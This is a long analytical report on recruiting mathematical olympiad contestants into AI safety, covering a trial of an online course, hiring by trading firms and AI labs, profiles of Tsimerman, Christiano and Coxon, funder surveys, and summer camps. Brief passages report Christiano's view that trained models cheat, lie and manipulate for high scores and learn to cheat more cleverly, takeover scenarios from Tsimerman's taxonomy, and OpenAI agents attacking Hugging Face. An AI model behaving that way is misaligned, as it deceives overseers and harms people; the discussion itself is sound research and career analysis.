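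After a pilot, the economists gave all the students a selection test and sorted them into groups of four with similar scores. In each group, two students chosen at random got a place on an 18-week course in advanced combinatorics from Art of Problem Solving, an American company that has taught most of the recent members of the American IMO team. The course had a weekly 90-minute live class and homework with individual feedback. The other two students got the textbook and a study plan. About twenty weeks after the start, all the students could sit an exam written for the trial, with prizes of $500 for the top third.

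The offer of a place raised exam results by a modest average of 0.165 standard deviations. About half of the students with a place did a week's work or less, while 15% kept going to the end. Test scores, family background and the other information the economists had at the start explained only about 10% of the variation in effort.

To estimate what the course did for students who worked at it, they used the random offer as a lever. Students with a place were active for about one month on average, so 0.165 is roughly the benefit of one month. The full course lasted about four months, which gives

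0.16 × 4.1 ≈ 0.66 standard deviations.

This assumes that each month helps equally and that the offer improved results only by getting students to work on the course. If the offer also improved results by making students more confident, for example, 0.66 would be too high.

Agarwal and Gaule had hoped to help students with the fewest opportunities most, but the estimated gains were larger for students in capital cities (0.27 standard deviations, against 0.05 elsewhere) and for those above the median on the selection test (0.25, against almost nothing for those below it). Neither difference is statistically conclusive. The estimated gains at the IMO are also tentative, because only 39 of the students went on to compete there.

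The economists registered the trial in advance, which limits their freedom to pick flattering results, but their own charity ran the programme. About 40% of students in both groups skipped the exam, and the main analysis gives them a score of zero. The finding about effort is harder to dispute because the company logged the students' work every week. Half of them hardly used the free course, although they were among the keenest young mathematicians in their countries and were offered cash. A reading list on AI risk sent to medallists would probably get a similar response.

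### Trading firms and AI companies

By 2012, one gold medallist had heard from nobody in twenty years, but a reader of xquant described trading firms that now seek out contestants. This reader had taken part in three international competitions and owned eight T-shirts from Jane Street, a trading firm in New York. The reader said such firms sponsor everything in mathematics and informatics and ask contestants to apply once they reach university. The Mathematical Association of America thanked Jane Street for supporting the 2026 American IMO team.

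The sponsorship seems to work. Das counted 47 medallists at Jane Street, making it the third-largest employer on his list. Since 2014, sixteen members of the Chinese and American IMO teams have interned at trading firms that rely on mathematics, ten of them at Jane Street. eFinancialCareers reports that Citadel, a rival, typically has 20 to 30 interns a year who have competed in olympiads, and that it pays interns about $20,000 a month.

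Medallists who go into finance do not always stay. Zhuo Qun Song, the most decorated contestant in the IMO's history, did two internships at Jane Street and then spent two years as a researcher at Citadel. According to eFinancialCareers (2023), he left in 2022 and returned to mathematics for a doctorate. Safety organisations may therefore be able to recruit medallists in their mid-twenties, after a first job in finance.

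AI companies are newer competitors for medallists, and they are more of a problem for AI safety because they offer work on the same technology. By mid-2025 OpenAI was among the four largest employers in xquant's data on gold medallists. In 2026 Das found 38 medallists at OpenAI and 15 at Anthropic, together about 0.6% of the people he traced. He counted them whatever their job, so the share who work on safety must be smaller. Google employs far more medallists than either company. Universities also compete for AI talent. One writer whom xquant recommends found that many Chinese medallists joined Kaiming He's laboratory after he moved to MIT in 2024.

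Some medallists work for AI companies by the hour. In 2025 xquant came across advertisements offering people with olympiad medals up to $65 an hour to write proofs of hard problems for models to learn from. Several of the advertisements may have been for the same job at xAI. Companies also need people to mark their models' work. When OpenAI tested a model on the 2025 IMO problems, three former medallists marked each proof independently and had to agree on the score. They gave the model 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Alex Wei, who led the project, has a gold medal from the informatics olympiad.

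xquant doubted that many gold medallists would want the tutoring jobs. At forty hours a week, Citadel's interns earn about $115 an hour, nearly twice as much. Tutoring is also a poor route into safety research, since its purpose is to make models better at mathematics.

### Is it a failure to leave mathematics?

Recruiters for AI safety ask many of these students to give up mathematics research, which can feel like an admission of failure among former contestants. Evan Chen criticised this attitude on his blog in 2016. He wrote that alumni of the American summer training camp used to fall into two groups, those who took the "right and virtuous path" into mathematics research and those who "defected" to software or finance. The unspoken message was that people dropped out of research because they were less clever than those who stayed.

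Chen traced part of the problem to the common remark that olympiads are very different from research. He agreed, but said that nobody tells a table tennis champion that table tennis isn't tennis, as though she had failed at something. He argued that people say this about olympiads because researchers have claimed the word "mathematics" for their own work, which makes contests look like preparation for research. A student who tries research and dislikes it may then decide that they were never any good at mathematics. Chen thought contests were worthwhile in themselves, and that society needs people who can solve hard problems in many other careers. He quoted Richard Rusczyk, the founder of Art of Problem Solving, who said he would be very disappointed if all his students became mathematicians, and would love to see some of them in Congress.

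Some of his readers disagreed, pointing out that the remark comforts students who love mathematics but do badly in contests, and Chen conceded this. Another thought the contestants were the real snobs, because they respect only other contestants and hard technical problems. The reader wrote that finance firms exploit this attitude by promising a job among clever people, and that it keeps contestants out of public service, law and medicine. Chen accepted that the olympiad community is elitist. If the reader is right, it will be easier to interest medallists in technical safety research than in AI policy.

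Chen's argument helps recruiters because students can take it as permission to leave, but his later writing is less helpful to them. In *Where do all the smart, curious, earnest kids go these days?*, Chen (2024) complains that students now feel obliged to work on whatever is considered most important or prestigious, even when something else interests them more. At the training camp, a selection test that he had enjoyed as a teenager now felt like a funeral. Adults had tried to relieve the pressure by telling students that contests don't matter, but many students responded by competing over research projects instead. A recruiter who tells seventeen-year-olds that AI risk is the most important problem in the world could easily add to that pressure, and would struggle to tell which students are curious about the problem and which only want prestige.

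## Contestants who went into AI safety, AI laboratories or policy

Das's count of medallists at AI companies shows where they work, but not what they do there or why they took the job. Individual careers help explain both. The two best-documented are those of Jacob Tsimerman, who turned to AI safety at 38, and Paul Christiano, who has worked on it since his early twenties.

### Jacob Tsimerman

Tsimerman was born in Kazan in 1988 and grew up in Israel and Canada. At 12 he entered the Canadian olympiad and got most of the five problems wrong. Afterwards he worked for hours at a blackboard at the University of Toronto until he solved one of the geometry problems. He then practised olympiad problems for five hours a day instead of doing his homework. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he won a gold medal at the IMO in 2003 and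 another in 2004 with a perfect score. He then stopped competing because he could only make his record worse.

Unlike many mathematicians, he thinks contests are good preparation for research. "Competition math teaches you to sit with one problem for many hours," he told the magazine, even when you are almost certainly stuck. During his doctorate at Princeton he interned for two months at Jane Street and worked part-time for another investment firm. He liked the hard problems and clever colleagues but preferred research, where projects were longer and freer. In 2021 he and two colleagues posted a proof of the André–Oort conjecture, which links arithmetic to geometry. On 23 July 2026 he received one of that year's four Fields Medals.

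For a long time Tsimerman did not believe that AI would become very powerful. The Vietnamese Znews report *Thấy gì khi siêu sao làng Toán học đầu quân* (2026) dates his change of mind to 2022, when he tried ChatGPT. He reasoned that a program that could chat about chocolate and write poems could presumably learn to write equations too. He then watched AI solve problems that he might have worked on himself. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. Tsimerman had tried to solve that problem without success.

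In the summer of 2025 Tsimerman co-wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which classifies the ways AI could lead to the death of everyone, or almost everyone. Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026), a Hungarian report of an interview he gave to *New Scientist*, describes some of the scenarios. In one, machines indifferent to people crowd out food production without anyone intending harm. In another, AI agents deliberately turn on humanity. In a third, countries use AI to fight wars of unprecedented destruction. Tsimerman said he wanted to make the danger concrete enough for people to work out countermeasures. He published the paper a year before he announced any job at an AI company, which helps to date his concern.

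Tsimerman made that announcement at the press conference after the Fields ceremony, when somebody asked the four winners what they would do next. He said he was about to start at OpenAI. Of the others, one planned to continue with differential equations, one wanted to try AI, and one had no plans. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, he told the *Toronto Star* that no question today matters more than AI safety, and that he could do the most about it inside a machine learning laboratory. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, was less impressed and said it was "like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager."

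Tsimerman has a low opinion of current safety methods. Qubit reports his view that developers ask a model to be nice, check whether it is, and do little more if it stays nice for long enough. He would prefer strictly controlled tests in which a model cannot take certain actions until some other condition holds, though he admits that this is much easier to say than to do. He also wants mathematicians to prove that large systems of AI agents will not act in unintended ways, and governments and international bodies to examine every model before its release.

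Within weeks, in September, Tsimerman announced that he and Andrew Critch, of the University of California, Berkeley, were founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), with himself as scientific director. According to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026), it will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. The first $10 million came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It is unclear whether Tsimerman ever started at OpenAI. Hemmadi writes that he took leave from Toronto to work there, whereas Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, writes that he announced the job and then founded the institute instead. The institute plans to work with OpenAI and other laboratories.

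His reasons for leaving mathematics are mixed. He fears what AI could do, but he also expects it to be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because he worries that he would be preparing them for a career that may not exist. He most loves being the first to solve a hard problem, and he has written that people like him may not want to continue if machines take that away. AI therefore gave him a new problem to work on and made his old work less attractive, and recruiters were not responsible for either change.

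His case counts against the third claim of the 2012 argument, that recruiters should reach people before they choose a career. Tsimerman had been a mathematician for his whole adult life, and he changed direction 22 years after his last olympiad. But ChatGPT did not exist in 2012, so a recruiter who approached him then would have had to persuade him by argument alone, and he was a sceptic.

### Paul Christiano

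Christiano entered the field much earlier. When he made the American team in 2008, MAA (2008) reported that he spent most of his time on the piano, programming, mathematics and computer science, and that he had been interested in mathematics for as long as he could remember. The International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* for that year lists him in 116th place, with 23 points and a silver medal. Two points fewer would have meant a bronze. His score was the lowest on the American team, so a recruiter who ranked the six members by score would have called him last. One case proves little, but it fits the finding that scores explain only a small part of the differences between contestants' later careers.

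MIRI's transcript shows that by 2013 Christiano was working on one of the institute's problems in mathematical logic. He was at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Christiano now leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small charity in Berkeley working on a theoretical alternative in case today's safety methods fail. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its Safety and Security Committee.

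Christiano is also the clearest example of a contestant who went into policy. He was head of safety at the United States government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and still advises it (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). The job required an understanding of the technology, so his career there does not show that olympiad contestants are likely to do well in policy work more generally.

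In three public lectures in 2026, Christiano argued that current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and said they should probably slow down now.

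Mike Winer, a former child prodigy in physics, also gave up a promising career in the field to join ARC in 2024, according to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian summary of a *New York Times* article. ARC's eight employees are looking for a mathematical way to know in advance what an AI system will do, and Winer tells visitors that they do not have the answers. When a visiting researcher described how it felt to see AI solve in hours what he had expected to work on for years, Winer replied that it hurts one's pride, but that he worried far more about everyone he knows dying. The article also mentions outsiders who regard the Berkeley group as an echo chamber, and professional forecasters who put the risk of human extinction from AI below 1%.

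ARC and MAISI are exceptions to the earlier conclusion that safety research no longer depends much on new theorems. Both exist because serious mathematicians think it should. So far, at most a few dozen people are working on this, and neither group has shown that its approach can make a powerful system safe.

### The British team of 2016

Neel Nanda won gold for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2016 with 30 points, according to the olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* for that year. He won gold again in 2017 with 25 points, the minimum for gold. He went on to lead research at Google DeepMind into the inner workings of neural networks.

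One of his teammates in both years, Jacob Coxon, won silver and then bronze. In September 2026 a researcher of the same name resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could destroy humanity. They may well be the same man, since the researcher studied mathematics at Cambridge, but the shared name and subject don't prove it.

Whoever Coxon was at seventeen, his career matters to anyone who recruits mathematicians. According to The Bhutanese, he spent about three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, and better pretraining makes models more capable. Many people who have left AI companies with public warnings worked on safety, but Coxon had helped to build the capabilities he came to fear. Huamani (2026) reports that he resigned because he thought Anthropic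 and its competitors were not acting responsibly. He left two months before he would have received his first shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Giving up the shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, although it has no bearing on whether he is right.

### How they came to the work

Recruiters usually think of five routes into the field: a summer programme, online writing, doctoral study, friends, and a company's offer. Christiano's early work for MIRI puts him close to the online writing and doctoral routes, since MIRI's staff argued for its problems online and a doctoral student working on theory might take up problems of that kind. Tsimerman was already convinced when a company's offer brought him to the point of moving. Coxon spent three years at AI companies before he publicly broke with them.

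Tsimerman changed after seeing what AI could do in his own subject, which suggests a sixth route that hardly existed in 2012. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum post by a mathematician, reports a similar change among colleagues. They used to stare incredulously when the writer explained the argument that advanced AI could kill everyone. A year later some of them still stare, but they also ask what they should do now, and the writer has no good answer. People in this position have already heard of the risk, and many take it seriously, so they mostly lack a place to work on it.

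As far as the public record shows, none of these careers began with a summer camp or a free book. This is weak evidence that camps and books fail to recruit people, because journalists profile Fields medallists and people who resign in protest, but rarely somebody who went to a camp at sixteen and now has a junior research job.

### Why a list of names gives no rate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people do research on AI safety and that 12 of them once competed at the IMO. That looks like a lot, and anyone who worked in the field would notice it. But if 12,000 people have competed at the IMO, very few of them became safety researchers:

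*share of researchers who were contestants = 12 ÷ 200 = 6%*

*share of contestants who became researchers = 12 ÷ 12,000 = 0.1%*

Both figures are correct. A recruiter who is deciding whether to invite contestants needs the second, which is one in a thousand.

The 12,000 is close to the number of places at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2005 to 2025. The published yearly totals add up to 12,034, although many contestants took more than one place. Agarwal and Gaule found that 4,710 people took the 6,292 places between 1981 and 2000, or about three people for every four places. At the same ratio, roughly 9,000 people took the 12,034 places, and the 12 researchers would be one in 750.

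A list of successes supplies neither of these shares, because it leaves out the contestants who did something else and includes only those insiders whom somebody happened to notice. This chapter includes Tsimerman, one of the four Fields medallists of 2026, because he announced a move into AI safety, so his case is not evidence that a quarter of top mathematicians will do the same.

Even a true rate of one in a thousand would need to be compared with the rate among other strong students of mathematics and computing, because recruiters choose between those students and contestants. A comparison with the general public would make contestants look extraordinary, since hardly any of the public work on AI safety. If the other 188 researchers in the example came from a pool of 188,000 other strong students, their rate would also be one in a thousand, and an IMO record would not help a recruiter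 predict who is likely to enter the field. If the pool were ten times larger, contestants would be ten times as likely as the others to enter. Some of that difference could still come from a decade of camps and free books aimed at contestants, and some could be a selection effect.

### Do recruiters supply the AI companies?

The most serious objection to this outreach is that it may lead some students to build advanced AI, adding to the risk. To convince a clever teenager that AI could be dangerous, a recruiter has to convince them that it could be extremely powerful, which may make them want to build it. Safety work and building AI require much the same skills, and AI companies pay well. Coxon, a talented mathematician, spent three years doing pretraining research.

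Research meant to make AI safer can also speed up its development. Wiblin, who introduced Christiano's lectures, calls reinforcement learning from human feedback a key technique that made ChatGPT possible. It made models much better at doing what people asked, which was both a safety aim and what customers wanted. ChatGPT then helped start the race among companies that now worries Christiano, and it convinced Tsimerman that AI was worth worrying about. Nobody knows what would have happened without this research, since another laboratory might have found the technique a year later.

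One common defence is that the companies would have filled their pretraining jobs anyway, so an extra applicant adds little, whereas safety research has fewer good people and gains more from each one. This argument has some merit, but recruiters cannot rely heavily on it, because they justify choosing olympiad winners by saying that an exceptional person can be worth many good ones. If that is true of safety research, it is probably also true of pretraining, and an exceptional recruit who ends up there does much more damage than a good one.

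The better argument for joining these companies is that safety-minded employees reduce the risk. They can study models before anyone else sees them and object before a release. Tsimerman chose OpenAI for this reason, and recent events give the argument some support. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI cancelled its latest model after tests revealed safety problems, and stopped training its most advanced models. This required people to design the tests and take the results seriously. Employees of the leading companies have also signed an open letter calling for the United States to build the means to pause or slow AI development.

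However, those decisions came only after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, and some of the people best able to judge the reply no longer believe it. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he left after three and a half years and wrote that AI firms are not being "nearly careful enough", because the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. If the culture is the problem, one more careful employee will not change it much. Tsimerman also chose to build his institute outside the companies.

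The reply is convincing for people with authority over what a company trains or releases, but much less so for everyone else. It does not cover someone who takes a pretraining job and happens to be worried about AI. Organisers who report how many former students work at OpenAI or Anthropic should therefore give the number who work on safety separately, because some of the other jobs may contribute to the harm the organisers set out to prevent.

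## Surveys of people who work on catastrophic risk

Surveys can reach people whom journalists rarely profile. Open Philanthropy ran two, in 2020 and 2023, to learn how people had come to work on catastrophic risk and which of the projects it might fund had helped them. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, also runs an open survey of the effective altruism movement. None of the published results include the number of respondents who had been olympiad contestants, but they include figures on how people first heard of these ideas and how old they were.

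### Whom Open Philanthropy asked

For the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy sought people who did "longtermist" work or might soon do it. Longtermists give great weight to effects on the far future. Many of the people surveyed worked on AI, biological threats, or recruiting others.

Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in these fields to recommend people with promising careers. It asked them to suggest only people they would spend at least a few hours a year helping, and whom they would rather keep in the field than see $150,000 donated to their second-favourite organisation. Open Philanthropy also preferred people whose careers had come to look much more promising since mid-2017. Some of the advisers worked for organisations that the survey asked about.

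Of the 242 people invited, 217 answered. Each received $200 and probably spent about three hours on the survey. This 90% response rate is unusually high, so refusals are not a serious problem. The choice of whom to invite does limit the results, which Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, describes as mainly "data about success stories". They contain very little about people who started towards this work and turned away, or who might have started under other conditions. The respondents also knew that a major funder of their field would see their names next to their answers.

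*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) found that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. 44% had earned their first degree at one of them, compared with about 15% of respondents to the effective altruism movement's open survey of 2019. About two-thirds had studied science, engineering or mathematics, and 39% had a doctorate or were working on one.

MIT stood out for its size. It had educated 7% of the respondents as undergraduates, while Oxford and Cambridge had educated 8% each, but MIT had only about 4,500 undergraduates and the other two about 12,000 each. For every thousand undergraduates, that gives

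*MIT: 0.07 × 217 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 3.4 respondents*

*Oxford or Cambridge: 0.08 × 217 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.4 respondents*

The figures are too weak to show that olympiad contestants are unusually likely to enter the field, even though MIT takes about half of each recent year's IMO gold medallists, by xquant's count. Yale's rate was about as high as MIT's, and all these rates depend on whom the advisers happened to know. Open Philanthropy would have learned far more by adding a question about olympiads to its survey.

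### What the respondents credited

Open Philanthropy asked people to list what, since the age of 11, had most increased their expected positive impact on the world compared with peers of similar ability and background. Respondents then picked the four most important items. "Impact" here means their own estimate of how much more good they would do, which nobody checked against their research or other work.

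Respondents named 867 top factors in these open answers. A little under half clearly involved effective altruism or related communities. The others included medical school, an altruistic temperament and a supportive family.

Open Philanthropy also showed people a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places, and asked how much each had helped or hindered them. It turned the answers into points:

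*impact points = 10 × "helped a lot" + 3 × "helped" + 1 × "slightly helped"*

and subtracted points for hindrances on the same scale. One person whom a book helped a lot counts as much as ten people whom it helped slightly.

In a second version of the scores, Open Philanthropy and its advisers weighted each respondent's points by their guess of how much good that person's career would do. OpenAI scored much better in this version because its employees tended to get high weights and to speak well of their employer. The result partly reflects the funder's opinion of OpenAI staff in 2020, shortly before several of them left to found Anthropic.

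Rose reports that across the 34 items, organisations received 60–70% of the credit, books and other writings 20–30%, and local groups and online forums 10–20%. In the open answers, where people could also name individuals they had dealt with directly, organisations got roughly 40% of the credit, individuals 30%, writings 15%, and groups and forums 10%. Conversations seem to have mattered about twice as much as reading, although many of those conversations probably happened at events that an organisation had paid for.

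A few organisations and writers did well on every measure Open Philanthropy used: 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice; the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences; local and university groups; Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer and Yudkowsky, for their writings. OpenAI, CFAR (the Californian charity that teaches reasoning skills) and LessWrong did well on only some measures. The highest-scoring items got about 40 times as many points as the lowest-scoring, a smaller gap than Open Philanthropy had thought possible. The totals don't account for cost, so a cheap project with a low total could still have been better value for money.

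The exact ranking of influences is not very reliable. Open Philanthropy came first or second when people saw its name on a list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they had to think of their own answers. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth contradicted themselves by leaving an item out of their top influences after preferring it to the others earlier in the form.

### Where are the camps and the novel?

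Neither SPARC nor its European counterpart ESPR is among the strongest influences listed in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey. Their absence does not show that they did badly, because Open Philanthropy published only the top ten on each measure. It feared that readers would judge the low scorers more harshly than the evidence justified. CFAR, SPARC's first sponsor, made the list mainly through its workshops for adults and programmes it ran with MIRI.

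The influence of Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is a little easier to trace. When asked how they first met these ideas, respondents mentioned it somewhat more often than people did in the movement's open survey of the same year. Its share depends on a judgement call, because the novel was credited even when a friend had casually recommended it, if the respondent then read all of it and moved on to LessWrong. Even under this rule, personal contact was the most common route, at about 26%. No one person had introduced more than two of the respondents.

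### The second survey

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) reports the results of the 2023 survey. It was written by Asya, a member of the team that ran both surveys at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The team uses "capacity-building" to mean bringing people into the field and training them. The 329 respondents included staff of AI companies and safety organisations as well as people early in their careers. They again named their four most important influences without seeing a list, and Asya sorted the answers into categories.

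| People who named it | Influence |
|---|---|
| 82 (25%) | University groups |
| 66 (20%) | 80,000 Hours |
| 38 (12%) | Effective altruism conferences |
| 37 (11%) | Yudkowsky's writing |
| 22 (7%) | "Broad group" |
| 17 (5%) | Will MacAskill's writing |
| 15 (5%) | Lightcone, which runs LessWrong (12 for LessWrong itself) |
| 14 (4%) each | Singer's writing; Open Philanthropy |
| 12 (4%) each | Bostrom's writing; Toby Ord's writing |
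| 11 (3%) | The Effective Altruism Forum |
| 9 (3%) each | Redwood Research, a safety organisation (7 for its training camps); Future of Humanity Institute; Scott Alexander's writing |
| 7 (2%) each | ESPR; the FTX Foundation; the Global Challenges Project, which runs student workshops |
| 6 (2%) each | Atlas Fellowship, for school students; MATS, which trains safety researchers; Centre for Effective Altruism |
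| 5 (2%) each | An online AI safety course; Karnofsky's blog *Cold Takes*; Global Priorities Institute; Rethink Priorities |

Asya's main finding is that 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. Because each person had four chances to name one, funded projects' share of all the influences could be much smaller. If everybody in the 60% named exactly one, that share would be only 60 ÷ 4 = 15%. The whole table, which includes several authors, accounts for about a third of the possible answers. The remaining answers included "my partner" and "inherent curiosity".

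University groups and 80,000 Hours were near the top in both years. CFAR came fourth among the unprompted answers in 2020, though fewer than 16 people named it, and is missing from the 2023 table. Some of the 2023 newcomers, such as MATS and the Atlas Fellowship, did not exist in 2020. The two years are hard to compare further because Open Philanthropy reported the 2020 results as shares of all answers and the 2023 results as shares of people.

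The 2023 table is the best survey evidence that camps for school students have influenced people now in the field. At most 4% of respondents mentioned ESPR or the Atlas Fellowship, which received 13 mentions in total. The table lists only items with at least five mentions and does not include SPARC, so probably no more than four people named it. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* is not listed separately and may be included in the 37 mentions of Yudkowsky's writing.

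The camps' numbers are hard to interpret for two reasons. A camp that teaches a few dozen teenagers a year can't get as many mentions as a website open to everyone, so seven mentions could be a good result for ESPR. But some of the people who named a camp may have worked there rather than attended as students. In one of the career stories that Asya published alongside the survey, a man called Aric met a future colleague while teaching at the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for school students that he had not attended as a student, and she later brought him into 80,000 Hours' video work.

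Organisations that did well in these surveys have cited them. McCurdy, who is head of groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism, cites unreleased results from Open Philanthropy in *Rekindling the Fire* to show that university groups received more mentions than any other community-building effort. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives the 60% as "over 60%" and describes the respondents simply as people in the field, although some were only likely to enter it. 80,000 Hours was the second most common answer and gets money from Coefficient Giving.

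Asya, whose post encourages people to take jobs in capacity-building, goes further and writes that past work has had "large and predictable effects" on people now in AI safety. The surveys provide some evidence that the effects were large, at least in the respondents' own judgement, but they can't show that the effects were predictable, because Coefficient Giving surveyed only people who were already in the field or likely to enter it. To predict how a camp will affect its next hundred students, it would need to know what happened to the last hundred, including those who took no further interest in AI.

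### How the wider movement recruits

Rethink Priorities' survey is open to anyone in the effective altruism movement, including people who care mainly about poverty or animals. The most recent edition, from 2024, had 2,078 respondents. The most common answers to where they first heard of effective altruism were a personal contact (18%), 80,000 Hours (16%) and a book, article or blog post (13%). The same three were the most common in Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022*, at 23%, 14% and 13%.

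Routes into effective altruism have changed a lot since the case for recruiting young mathematicians first appeared on LessWrong. In 2014, 39% of respondents had first heard of the movement on that forum, but by 2024 the share was below 10%. Yudkowsky's novel was the most mentioned book in 2022 after those by Singer and MacAskill, but in 2024 only about five people named it as the book that had introduced them. Others probably mentioned it under LessWrong, which was a separate answer.

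Rethink Priorities also looked at whether recruiters were responsible for people's first contact with the movement. In 31% of the cases it could classify, somebody had actively promoted the movement, for example through an advertisement or a student group. In another 24%, people had found material that members of the movement had made, often by searching the internet for an ethical career. The other 45% had come into contact in neither way, and many of them had heard from a friend. The 31% probably understates what recruiters achieve, because the friend may have joined through a student group or a camp. The role of friends fits Chen's view that networks are a large part of what contests offer.

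The open survey doesn't rely on a funder's list of promising people, but it is biased towards the organisations that advertise it. Nearly a fifth of respondents reached it through 80,000 Hours, and leaving them out cuts that charity's share of first contacts from 16% to 12%. People who have drifted away from the movement are also unlikely to answer, so the open survey doesn't fill the largest gap in Open Philanthropy's survey.

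### Would sixteen have been better?

The median respondent to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey was 20 when they first heard of effective altruism or related ideas, such as existential risk. Twenty-seven percent were 18 or younger, and Rose reports that 9% were 16 or younger. The 2026 post gives no ages for the second survey.

Open Philanthropy also asked what age would have been best for them to hear, and the average answer was about 16. Many wished they had known before university, because it would have changed what they studied. Some who wanted to hear even earlier remembered caring about ethics as young teenagers and being dissatisfied with how little ordinary charitable activities seemed to achieve. Only five people would have preferred to hear later. Three of them had heard at 18 or younger, and they made up about 6% of everyone who heard that young.

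Rose recognized that these answers might be unreliable. People may want to appear to have always been sympathetic to the cause, or may misremember their younger selves as more like their present selves. Even allowing for this, Rose took the answers as meaningful evidence that outreach to high schools was promising.

The answers support a modest version of this conclusion. Some people who will later do this work are receptive at 16, and hearing about it then could save them from choosing a degree they regret. But everyone who answered entered or approached the field without a funder making a special effort to reach them at 16. For most of them, earlier outreach would have sped up their entry into a career they were going to choose anyway. A recruiter who pays for a camp usually also hopes to attract people who would not otherwise enter the field, and the question about the best age doesn't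 measure how many there would be.

Nor does the 27% show whether teenagers are good people to approach. About 195 respondents gave their age at first contact, so roughly 53 had heard by 18 and 142 had heard later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people heard of these ideas in all. If 1,000 of them were 18 or younger, then

*53 ÷ 1,000 = 5.3% of the younger group and 142 ÷ 9,000 = 1.6% of the older group*

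ended up in the survey, and teenagers look like the better prospects by far. If 5,000 of them were 18 or younger, the shares are 1.1% and 2.8%, and recruiters should wait until students reach university. The survey answers would be the same in both cases. Nobody has published how many people heard of these ideas at each age.

One bias in the 2020 survey makes school outreach look less effective than it was. Open Philanthropy's advisers usually took two to four years to notice somebody, so a student who heard about catastrophic risk at 16 in 2018 was probably still unknown to them in 2020. The survey therefore missed most of what the camps of the late 2010s had achieved. This may partly explain why ESPR appears in the 2023 table.

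Some of the stories Asya collected show how long early contact can take to have an effect. Ryan, who now co-leads MATS, read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and LessWrong in high school. He did not expect powerful AI soon until about 2020, when he was doing a doctorate in physics and met the idea again through effective altruism. He worried first about climate change, then about nuclear winter, and then about AI. Delays like his are a problem if, as one commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* thinks, AI is advancing too fast for recruiters to spend much on the early stages.

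Max's story is more encouraging for school outreach. In high school, he decided that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that somebody should make sure it went well, but he didn't know anyone was working on the problem until he met people at college. He didn't need persuading, and a single book or conversation could have saved him several years. The surveys do not show how many teenagers are like him, or whether olympiads are a good place to look for them.

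## Free summer programmes for mathematically gifted teenagers

A summer camp can give a teenager a week or more with adults who already work on catastrophic risk. The three best-known camps are SPARC in the United States, ESPR in Europe, and the Atlas Fellowship, which ran in California and England and closed in 2023. None charged students, and Atlas also gave its students scholarships, at first of $50,000 each. Open Philanthropy has spent roughly $16 million on the three. Most of what is known about them comes from the organisers and Open Philanthropy's grant pages.

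### SPARC

*Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders* (Davey, 2018) lists Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang as the founders of SPARC. Critch later started Tsimerman's institute with him. Salamon ran CFAR, the charity that held SPARC's money, and Zhang, a mathematician, is still SPARC's director. Steinhardt taught at SPARC for years, although he had told MIRI in 2013 that he wasn't sure mathematicians had the best skills for making AI safe.

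SPARC held its first camp in 2012. Davey gives that year, as do the organisers in their appeal for donations, *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026*. A commenter on Muehlhauser's June 2012 post also mentioned having helped to choose the students. The evidence for 2013 is that Open Philanthropy wrote in *Center for Applied Rationality* (May 2016) that SPARC had existed for three years. A camp that began in the summer of 2012 would have been nearly four years old by then, so Open Philanthropy probably rounded down.

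The camp takes 30 to 35 students a year and looks for exceptional mathematical ability. Many of the 2016 students had scored near the top among Americans in national or international contests, and in 2018 Davey reported that most had won olympiads in mathematics or computing. Zhang also tried admitting excellent writers and original thinkers, and was pleased with them because they brought something the olympiad students lacked. According to the 2026 appeal, only three of about thirty students had been to the IMO.

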